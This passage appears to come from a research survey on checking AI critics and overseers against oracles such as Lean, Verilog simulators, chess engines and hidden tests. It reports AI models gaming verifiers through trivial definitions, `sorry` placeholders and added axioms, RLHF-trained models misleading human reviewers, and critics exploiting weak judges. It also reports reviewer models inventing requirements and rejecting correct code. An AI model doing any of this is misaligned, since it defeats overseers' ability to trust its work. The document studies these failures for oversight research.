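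A translator must also avoid improving the argument. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement for a Lean-based tool that gives students feedback, because a silent repair would keep students from seeing whether their reasoning holds. In a study of critics, a silent repair would make Lean accept the flawed step, and the critic who found the flaw would be marked wrong.

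### How often translations are wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks kept their original meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote the translations and could search Lean's library and revise its work after seeing Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges that they meant the same as the original. Three human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but failed this check and confirmed that 54 were wrong, which is more than a quarter of the translations that compiled. Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in well-formed translations, but nearly half of that gain failed the test of meaning.

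Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, but a closer review by two other AI models found a translation error in only four. On textbook mathematics, at least, the judge had become a larger source of error than the translators. A step from the middle of a long research proof may be harder to translate, because its meaning depends on everything the author has already assumed.

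### Passing the check without proving the claim

Apart from honest mistakes, there is a risk that a model rewarded for Lean's acceptance will find ways to get it without a real proof.

A model can get a proof accepted without solving the intended task by changing a definition. For example, if the task is to prove that a program always stops, the model can define "stops" as a property that every program has, which makes the proof valid but trivial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a 2026 run in which research agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, but the list doesn't reveal this trick because the trick changes only what the statement means.

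A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a benchmark problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. Its formal version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period and no sequence could satisfy the hypothesis.

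A cruder way to avoid proving a claim is to declare it as an axiom, which Lean allows for any claim, and then cite it in the proof. The placeholder `sorry` similarly makes Lean assume a step without proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on such a placeholder. LeanPRM's training data also contains one proof that has an explicit `sorry` but is labeled "correct".

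Models find these gaps during training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that was allowed to add its own commands and helper definitions and learned to cheat with them. Its developers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from an earlier step, which largely stopped the cheating. A bug in Lean itself, since fixed, made at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 look accepted although the kernel had not properly checked them.

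Benchmarks also contain many accidental defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used collections, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could certify the defect, for instance with a counterexample. These counts include repeats, since several versions share problems. Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic conventions. Lean defines 2 ÷ 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can silently change its meaning. Other statements lack a condition, such as the requirement that a space has finite dimension. A critic who called such a theorem false as stated would be correct, even though the benchmark treats it as provable.

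### Defences

Adamczewski's evaluation shows how to close most of the technical gaps. The model works in one isolated container, and only the text of its proof leaves it. A second container compiles the proof, and a third runs a program called SafeVerify, which makes these checks:

- It replays every part of the proof through a fresh copy of the kernel, so nothing that the model did to its own copy of Lean matters.
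- It rejects any proof that uses an axiom other than the three standard ones of Lean's mathematics. This also excludes `sorry`.
- It compares the theorem and its definitions with the experimenter's own copy, so the model can't prove an easier statement.

Adamczewski also ran all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator, an independent tool with the same purpose as SafeVerify. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and confirmed two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, which changed the count of solved conjectures from 147 to 144. The choice of checker therefore made little difference, but neither tool can detect an error in the experimenter's copy of a statement.

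Only an audit of the formal statement can show that it matches the intended theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large formalization in quantum complexity theory for which language models wrote all the Lean code. Automatic checks covered the axioms and unfinished steps, and a separate program compared the theorem with a fixed target. People, including an author of the original paper, then read the main theorem and every definition behind it, looking for weakened conclusions and hidden assumptions.

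On the platform *Prove2Me* (2026), people audit only the central statements of a proof, by comparing each with a plain-language version that a model writes from the Lean code. AI agents can add any number of intermediate steps, because the kernel checks whether these lead to the audited statements. This division of work suits flaws that people can't confirm, because the overseer or experimenter only has to understand the disputed step, even if its refutation is thousands of lines long.

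In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) report that an AI judge accepted a formula's translation as faithful even though its hypotheses about the zeros of a function could not all be true. They now replace each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and rerun the proof. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. They also test formulas numerically at sample points.

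On three collections of translations, combining these checks with AI judges let through fewer errors than using GPT-5.5 as the only judge. With the combined method, between 1.9% and 9.2% of the accepted statements were wrong, compared with 4.4% to 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone. But on formulas for special functions, the combined method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, which would then need another look.

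### Valid proofs about the wrong game

Translation is even harder when the claim is about something outside mathematics. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plays an unfamiliar video game, works out its rules, writes them in Lean and proves what is possible under them. In one puzzle, a block must reach an exit before its budget runs out. In all six runs, the system proved that the budget was too small.

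Such a proof can use a certificate, a table that gives each position a number *V* for the least cost still needed to win. Lean checks two things. At the goal, *V* must be zero or less. For every allowed move from a position *w* to a position *w′*, this must hold:

V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′)

No move can then lower *V* by more than it costs, so every route from the start to the goal, including those nobody has tried, costs at least the starting value of *V*.

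But the proof covers only the moves in the model. In one run, the system proved that winning a level takes at least 20 units, when the true minimum is 19. It had missed that the block collects any fuel it grows onto. The proof was valid for the model, but it ruled out winning with 19 units, which is possible in the real game. On another level, the system proved a minimum of 47 when the true figure was 36.

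Pan and colleagues also put errors into three such models on purpose. They compared a simple certificate checker written in Python with a procedure that combined Lean and a separate audit of the theorem statements:

| Planted error | Python checker | Lean and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 caught | 12 of 12 caught |
| Python and Lean versions of the model disagree | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
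| Reversed bound | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous statement | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong game rule | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or version of the model | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The audit caught the vacuous statements, which the kernel can accept. Neither method caught any wrong rules, because a proof can be valid even if the rules it relies on are false.

A valid proof can still help people or models find the wrong rule, because it depends on particular rules that they can test. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 received a model of a game with one false rule and had to find a move on which the model and the real game differed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs on one level. With a list of the rules the proof used, it succeeded in 29, almost as many as the 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false. On a harder level, the list raised the number of successes only from one to three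 out of 21. In each case, the evidence against the rule came from playing the game.

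## Simulators and game engines

Lean accepted valid proofs about games whose rules the system had misunderstood, and only playing the games exposed the mistake. A simulator likewise checks a design by running it. Chip designers describe circuits in code such as Verilog and simulate them to find faults before the chips are made.

### How a simulator labels a circuit

A test program called a testbench sends a series of inputs to the circuit, advances its clock, and compares its outputs with those of a reference circuit. The circuit is labeled "buggy" if the outputs ever differ and "correct" otherwise, although an untried input might still reveal a fault in a circuit labeled "correct".

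*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses such labels to test AI reviewers. It contains 114 pairs of small Verilog modules. The modules in each pair share a specification, but only one passes the testbench. In 97 pairs, the buggy module is a code-writing model's failed attempt at the task. Engineers planted the flaws in the other 17. A reviewer reads the specification and one module, without running anything, and returns a verdict and a short reason. Because each pair has one correct and one buggy module, a reviewer that rejects everything gets exactly half the verdicts right.

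Mahmud asked for a verdict instead of a repair because a model can often "repair" a module by writing a new one, without understanding the bug. Zhu and Ranawat (2026) found this problem with the collection that supplied most of these bugs. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, they asked models to repair 274 failed modules. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working module 51.6% of the time when it saw the specification and the faulty code, and 70.0% when it saw only the specification. GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.5% and 76.9% of the time, respectively. Any experiment that scores a critique by the repair it leads to could have the same problem.

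### Twelve reviewers without a simulator

Mahmud tested 12 models on all 228 modules. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, which is 24% of the correct modules and 4% of the buggy ones. Here are the results for six of the models:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Flagged bugs with the real defect named |
|---|---|---|---|
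| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 110 of 110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 113 of 113 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 111 of 114 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 105 of 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 103 of 112 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 47 of 84 |

Llama accounts for about half of the missed bugs. The other 11 models each missed at most four and differed mainly in how much correct code they rejected.

The reviewers rejected correct modules mainly because they misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that the specification didn't contain, or objected to legal but less common constructs. In one correct multiplier, the code shifts a four-bit number to the left and stores the result in eight bits. Verilog widens the number to eight bits before shifting it, but Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence, claiming that the shift would cut the result off at four bits.

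Some of these errors depend on whether the reviewer gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. By default, the reviewers gave the verdict first. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then concluded in its explanation that the module was buggy. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because the five verdicts were usually the same.

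### Correct verdicts with false reasons

The specification for one module requires everything to happen on a clock tick, but the code resets as soon as the reset signal arrives. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly flagged the module, but they blamed a valid construct elsewhere in the code and didn't mention the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted that construct but overlooked the reset, the only bug it missed in the test. Scoring by verdict alone gives GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 credit even though their reason was false.

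Mahmud audited the reasons given for all 1,309 correct detections to see how often they named the real defect. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the specification, both modules and the simulator's output, but not the reviewer's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. The reason named the real defect in 94% of cases. In 50 cases, the judges found that the reviewer had described a defect that didn't exist, and a person who checked these cases agreed with the judges on 48.

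The simulator doesn't show which line is at fault, so this part of the scoring depended on the judges. They rated explanations from their own model families more favourably, by up to nine percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case. A further check of 96 reasons the judges had accepted found no invented defects, so the 94% is probably about right.

That figure covers only buggy modules, but a reviewer that rejects a correct module also claims there is a defect. With those rejections included, 113 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 119 complaints (95%) named a real defect, compared with 103 of 179 (58%) for GPT-4.1 and 47 of 131 (36%) for Llama. An overseer who can't check the complaints would have good reason to trust Gemini and little reason to trust Llama.

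### Six working circuits with the label "buggy"

The benchmark originally had 120 pairs. After running the reviewers, Mahmud looked more closely at failures with few mismatches and at code with unusual timing. In six pairs, the supposedly buggy module did the same job as the reference and failed only because of how the simulator handles time.

Three of these modules contain an explicit delay, an instruction that makes the simulator wait before it updates an output. Their logic is identical to the reference, but the testbench reads the output before the delay ends. Tools that turn Verilog into a physical circuit ignore such delays.

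The other three modules fail at the start of the simulation. One copies its input to its output whenever the input changes. At time zero nothing has changed yet, so the output has no value, and 2 of 100 comparisons fail. All 12 reviewers called this module correct. The other two each fail one comparison because the reference sets its output to zero before the first clock tick, which the specification doesn't require.

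The reviewers accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 readings, and the benchmark counted every acceptance as a missed bug. Half of the 118 apparent misses therefore came from six of the 120 pairs. Removing those pairs lowered the measured miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

The faulty labels also distorted the results for a specially trained version of the code-writing model, which wrote some of the buggy modules. Most reviewers seemed to miss at least 30% of its bugs, but all of these apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. They were therefore not evidence that the training had taught the model to write bugs that reviewers can't see.

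A failing run normally serves as a witness, but here it proved only that the module and the reference behaved differently in one simulator. Whether the difference breaks the specification is a separate question. Zhu and Ranawat show how much can depend on it. They compared GPT-5.5's repairs with and without the specification, on 79 cases, and scored the same repairs in several ways:

| Check | Without specification | With specification |
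|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 200 clock cycles | 75.9% | 64.6% |
| Simulation, skipping the first cycle | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| Formal equivalence | 89.9% | 98.7% |

A formal equivalence checker tries to prove that two circuits behave identically under stated assumptions about how they start. According to this check, the specification helped. The full simulation gave the opposite result because of a single comparison made before the circuits had properly started. However, the formal check was inconclusive on 6 of the original 85 cases.

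Modules labeled correct can be mislabeled too. All 12 reviewers rejected one module labeled correct in the final benchmark. Its specification contains a table of required outputs, and for one combination of inputs the table requires a 1 where the module produces a 0. The testbench did not catch the error. The reviewers had read the table correctly, so 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false were justified.

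Mahmud's audit concentrated on failures with few mismatches, so it could have missed a quirk that spoils many comparisons. Mahmud notes that formal equivalence checks would also cover inputs that the testbenches omit. An easy first step is to check the cases where strong reviewers unanimously contradict the label. In this benchmark, that would have exposed one of the six timing problems and the mistaken reference. But correcting labels only where the reviewers disagree with them tends to raise the reviewers' scores, so experimenters should also audit a random sample of the other cases.

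### Why planted and natural flaws differ in difficulty

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also compared the natural bug with a planted one. The planted bugs were mutants, copies of the correct module with one automatic change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus. The 12 reviewer models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 readings (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 missed more natural bugs than mutants, so the direction of the result is fairly consistent. But the readings cover only 42 bugs of each kind, and a few difficult designs could account for much of the gap. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because they contain one visibly odd symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right.

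McAleese and colleagues found the opposite with CriticGPT: the inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the bugs people had already caught. The way each study obtained its bugs can explain the difference:

| | How the planted bugs arose | How the natural bugs entered the collection |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | Contractors tried to fool an AI critic | A person had noticed them |
| RTLReviewBench | A program changed one symbol | A testbench had detected them |

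Planted bugs are harder to find when they are designed to fool a critic, and natural bugs are easier to find if the sample includes only those that somebody noticed. In RTLReviewBench, nobody tried to hide the planted bugs, and the natural bugs included ones that a human reader might never have noticed. The two studies differ in both respects, and also in whether they measured people or models, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most.

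Other comparisons confirm that simple methods of planting bugs tend to produce ones that are easy to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, tools that feed a program generated inputs until it crashes. The fuzzers typically found planted bugs sooner than natural ones.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used the same coding agent to produce both deliberate and accidental bugs. They told it to break a program in some runs and to add a feature in others, keeping the cases where the new feature broke existing tests. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, but the weaker GPT-4o repaired a larger share of the accidental bugs than of the deliberate ones. The changes containing accidental bugs added an average of 416 lines, compared with 12 for deliberate bugs, so the accidental bugs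 may be harder because there is more code to search. Natural bugs aren't always harder than deliberate ones, since Claude repaired 63.5% of a set that researchers had recreated by undoing real changes to Python projects.

Differences in code length can distort comparisons between planted and real bugs. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, scored AI reviewers on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The best model got 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests, but the median example was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones. The scoring also treated the lines changed by the real fix as the location of the bug, although such fixes often include unrelated cleanup. The drop is large, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of it comes from the bugs being natural.

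One remedy is to plant more realistic faults. *VeriBugBench* (2026) bases its changes to Verilog code on empirical evidence and improves the projects' testbenches before using them. It keeps only faults that visibly affect a design's outputs, leaving 2,608 faults from 45 projects. This filter guarantees a witness for every fault, but it also removes faults that the testbench fails to trigger, which may be the hardest for reviewers.

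Natural bugs go through a similar filter. A collection based on failed tests contains no bugs that the tests miss, and one based on maintainers' fixes, such as PROBE, contains only bugs that somebody noticed. Paina and colleagues included fixes with no linked bug report because earlier research found that relying on such links produces small and biased collections.

Natural bugs that a machine detected are a better sample of flaws people can't confirm than planted flaws are, because no person had to notice or understand the natural bugs. An experimenter who adds planted flaws should match them to the natural ones in design and size and report the two sets of scores separately.

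### Checking chess commentary claim by claim

A computer can check most of a critique such as "this chess move is a blunder because it loses a bishop." *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ACT-Eval. A language model splits the commentary into single claims, each with the moves that lead to the position it describes. A claim can't be checked without its moves, because "White can capture the bishop" may be true after one reply and false after another. The model then divides each claim into smaller facts.

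A judge model, GPT-5.4, checks these facts with more than 15 tools. Some tools look up facts about the board, such as which squares a piece attacks or whether a move is legal. Others play out a sequence of moves or get an evaluation from the chess engine Stockfish. The judge must use at least one tool, and a claim counts as correct only if every fact in it is true.

One comment claimed that moving the queen to e4 put it in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The tools confirmed that the queen was in the centre, but showed that it did not attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocked the file, so the claim failed.

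Hebbar and colleagues asked six models to explain a move in each of 325 positions. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable facts wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.8% wrong. When the models could use the tools themselves, these rates fell to 9.2% and 7.5%.

ACT-Eval was also compared with GCC-Eval, an earlier method in which a language model grades commentary after seeing engine analysis and a reference comment. Of 500 comments, ACT-Eval found 264 in which at least half of the checkable facts were wrong. GCC-Eval gave 39.8% of these a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5. This comparison is somewhat unfair to GCC-Eval, because a false statement can still be relevant.

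A better test of the tools compares the same judge with and without them. Of 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong, the judge missed 21% with the tools and 48% without them. The sample is small, but the difference is large and doesn't depend on what "relevant" means.

The remaining mistakes come from how the judge used the tools. One comment said that White could not prevent a black knight from reaching b4. The judge tried several replies for White and found that the knight could still reach b4 after each one, but it marked the claim false even though this evidence supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a second judge, accepted the claim because it found that the obvious way to stop the knight seriously weakened White's position.

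Human players agreed with the judge far more often when it marked a claim as wrong (83% to 94% of the time, depending on the player) than when it marked one as correct (14% to 57%). Counting the players' "mostly correct" verdicts as "incorrect" lowers the second range, and the judge had approved only about 15 of the 50 claims in this study. Even so, ACT-Eval provides better evidence that a comment is wrong than that it is right.

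No tool can check some claims, such as that a bishop stands on its "most active" square, that the pieces work well together, or that a player has the initiative. ACT-Eval leaves such claims out of its accuracy score, so a commentator could raise that score by being vague. To counter this, Hebbar and colleagues also measure how many of an expert's main points each comment covers, using 125 positions with expert annotations. The best model covered 60.9%. This measure depends on one expert's choice of points, so a sound but different analysis gets no credit.

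### Why an engine's evaluation is not a proof

The rules of chess determine exactly whether a move is legal or a king is in check. Some predictions about later play can also be checked exactly. If an engine finds a forced checkmate, a program can confirm it by trying every possible reply, and for positions with seven or fewer pieces, exhaustive tables give the result with perfect play.

Most engine evaluations are estimates. Stockfish searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It plays far better than any human, but a deeper search can change its evaluation. It reports scores in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a score of 50 centipawns doesn't show which.

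*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used Stockfish to score models' moves in 1,500 positions. Pleiss and colleagues call the centipawn score a heuristic, but argue that it is reliable when averaged over many positions. A critic's claim usually concerns a single position, so the engine's errors don't average out. An error of 20 centipawns hardly matters when checking a claim that a move loses the queen, but it can change whether a claim that one quiet move is slightly better than another is scored as correct.

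ACT-Eval handles this problem by leaving out close cases when it scores judgements of a move's quality. It first turns the engine's score *c* into an estimated chance of winning, in percent:

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

It then compares the best move with the move played. A move that lowers W by up to 10 percentage points counts as good, 10 to 20 as an inaccuracy, and more than 20 as a mistake or blunder. In a level position, where W is 50%, a move that loses 105 centipawns lowers W to 40.5% and is good, while one that loses 115 lowers it to 39.6% and is an inaccuracy. The label changes over a difference of a tenth of a pawn, which another version of the engine might not reproduce. When a player is already ten pawns ahead, losing a pawn lowers W by only about one percentage point.

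Hebbar and colleagues dropped all 60 moves in the inaccuracy band because human annotators often disagree with the engine there for good practical reasons. In the remaining 265 positions, good and bad moves differ by at least ten percentage points, so small engine errors rarely matter. However, the method can't score critiques of the dropped moves, and 59 of the 60 came from a set of positions chosen because strong players were likely to make mistakes there.

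An experimenter who wants to keep such positions can treat a claim as unresolved unless the engine's margin is large and stays large in a deeper search. A critic stronger than the engine might well be right when the two disagree about a close position, but this check could not show it.

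## Experiments with an overseer who cannot see the answer

A hidden test or a chess engine can show that a critique is true, but a true critique doesn't help an overseer who doesn't believe it. In most of the experiments so far, the oracle scored the critic. The oracle can also score the overseer's decision, which measures whether a critique helps someone who can't check the work alone.

The experimenter hides the oracle's labels from the overseers, who judge some programs alone and others with a critique. Suppose 100 of 200 programs are flawed. Without critiques, the overseers accept 60 flawed programs and reject 10 sound ones. With critiques, they accept 35 flawed programs and reject 25 sound ones. Total errors fall from 70 to 60, so the critic helps overall, but false rejections more than double. An experimenter who reported only false acceptances would hide that increase.

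The measured benefit of critiques also depends on what the overseer sees when there is no critique. Some experimenters show only the work. Others add the author's arguments for it, an arrangement called consultancy. Those arguments can persuade the overseer to accept bad work, so a critic may look useful only because it counters them.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, scored overseers against machine-checkable ground truth without giving them a critic. They trained a small coding model to win approval, then asked ten students with Python experience to judge its programs. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the hidden tests for its problem, which averaged 34 per problem.

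The training reward approximated a hurried reviewer's judgment. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

After the training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The overall share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort does not explain the additional errors.

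Those programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, but its code was tidier and its error was easier to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the training code and found that it cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the programming problems. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. In the second task of the study by Wen and colleagues, answering questions about stories, the code cut most stories so short that the model lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues supplied whole stories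 and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment or the human judgements, and do not dispute the general risk. The students did approve those wrong programs, so the result is still good evidence of what people miss. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary training worsens the problem.

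The same pattern appears when the overseer is a model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer school mathematics questions, judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. Even a panel of three judges from different companies' model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Judges can also accept very simple mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a larger model accepted a solution that ends by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

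Zhou found a remedy, which is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the one under review. The false acceptance rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − *a*

Here *a* is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the other model got wrong. In Zhou's experiment it was about 93%, which limits false acceptance to 7%, so the judge could usually solve these problems itself when it tried. For a judge that can solve only one problem in eight, the limit is 87.5%, which guarantees almost nothing. That judge would also reject most correct answers, because it would rarely reach them itself.

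### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judges that often can't solve the task. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees, so it never has to attack a solution it thinks is right. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

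The judge saw the task and the solution but not the oracle's answer. For 976 competition programming problems, the oracle was a set of hidden tests, which can contain mistakes. The experiments also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A puzzle solution counted as correct only if it matched the target grid exactly.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge with a score called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", it combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

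F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the average of the two results. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is right 70% of the time but scores only 41 out of 100, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 12.5% | +14.0 |
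| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grids | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the last two, although the experiments could have missed effects of up to three to five points there. Where the critic helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false rejections stayed about the same. The critic typically gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

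Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. When it saw only the solution, it rejected too many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5.

The two grid results come closest to testing an overseer who can't see the answer, because the judges in those experiments could solve few of the puzzles themselves. These results are also the least precise, since with only 120 puzzles the data are consistent with a true gain anywhere from about 6 points to more than 20.

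The gain in the first pairing depended partly on the instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. Simpler instructions raised the judge's score without a critic by 8.2 points and left its score with a critic about the same, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the 122B model also raised the score without a critic, which reduced the gain from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

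Elasky and colleagues also tested whether any second speaker would have produced the same benefit. On two of the code pairings, they added a second proposer that defended its own solution. The larger judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse. The judge therefore seems to need an independent check of the solution rather than more advocacy.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. It is not enough for the model to criticise better than it solves problems, since that was true in all five pairings, including the two without a gain. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge working from the solution alone.

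Second, the judge must check what the critic says. Reviewers read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had worked something out for itself. In the successful pairings, it did so in at least 91% of cases when a full debate was available. As judge, gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of cases when only the proposer argued and 31% when a critic took part. It tended to summarise the disagreement and pick a side.

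Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either one would be enough alone. It also can't fully separate their effect from that of general ability, because the successful pairings used the most capable models. The conditions are a reasonable hypothesis drawn from five cases, and Elasky and colleagues present them that way. They also leave open whether the findings extend to tasks without exact answers.

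The later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's opening statement. A single critique also takes much less compute than a debate.

The earlier *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had likewise found that extra rounds made no difference. It tested debate on nine question-answering tasks in which each question had two possible answers. One model argued for each answer, and a judge chose between them. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every task, but the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy for debate to do better.

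A judge answering alone was the more demanding baseline. Debate beat this baseline when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did worse with it. Some of the benefit when the article was hidden must therefore come from debaters passing on missing information, which is a different skill from judging an argument.

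Elasky and colleagues also hid only the oracle's answer, but still found large gains in three pairings. Their critic could agree with a correct solution, while Kenton and colleagues' second debater always had to oppose the first, so the fact that it objected gave the judge no information. Elasky and colleagues' later study also used newer models and had the judge assess a full solution instead of choosing between two answers, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

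The studies agree that an opponent helps judges when the stronger model has chosen the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues found that judges noticed these errors much more often if an opponent also spoke. When the stronger model was right, an opponent made the judges slightly less accurate.

### Critics trained to persuade the judge

A developer might train a critic to win in order to make it more effective, but nobody did so in these two studies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it voted for the solution six times, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

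Without a critic, the solver soon learned to get wrong answers approved. The judge accepted more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, although such a limit may cut short a good explanation. When the researchers weakened the judge further, letting the solver answer the critique helped keep the judge reliable. Elasky and colleagues' null result for rebuttals, which applies to models not trained for the contest, may therefore not hold for models trained for it.

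### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Many studies use weak models as judges because they are cheap and can make thousands of decisions. In most of these studies, the weak model represents a person supervising a more capable AI. This substitution is reasonable for testing whether a training method is stable, or what happens when the critic is more capable than the judge. It is much less reliable for predicting whom people will believe.

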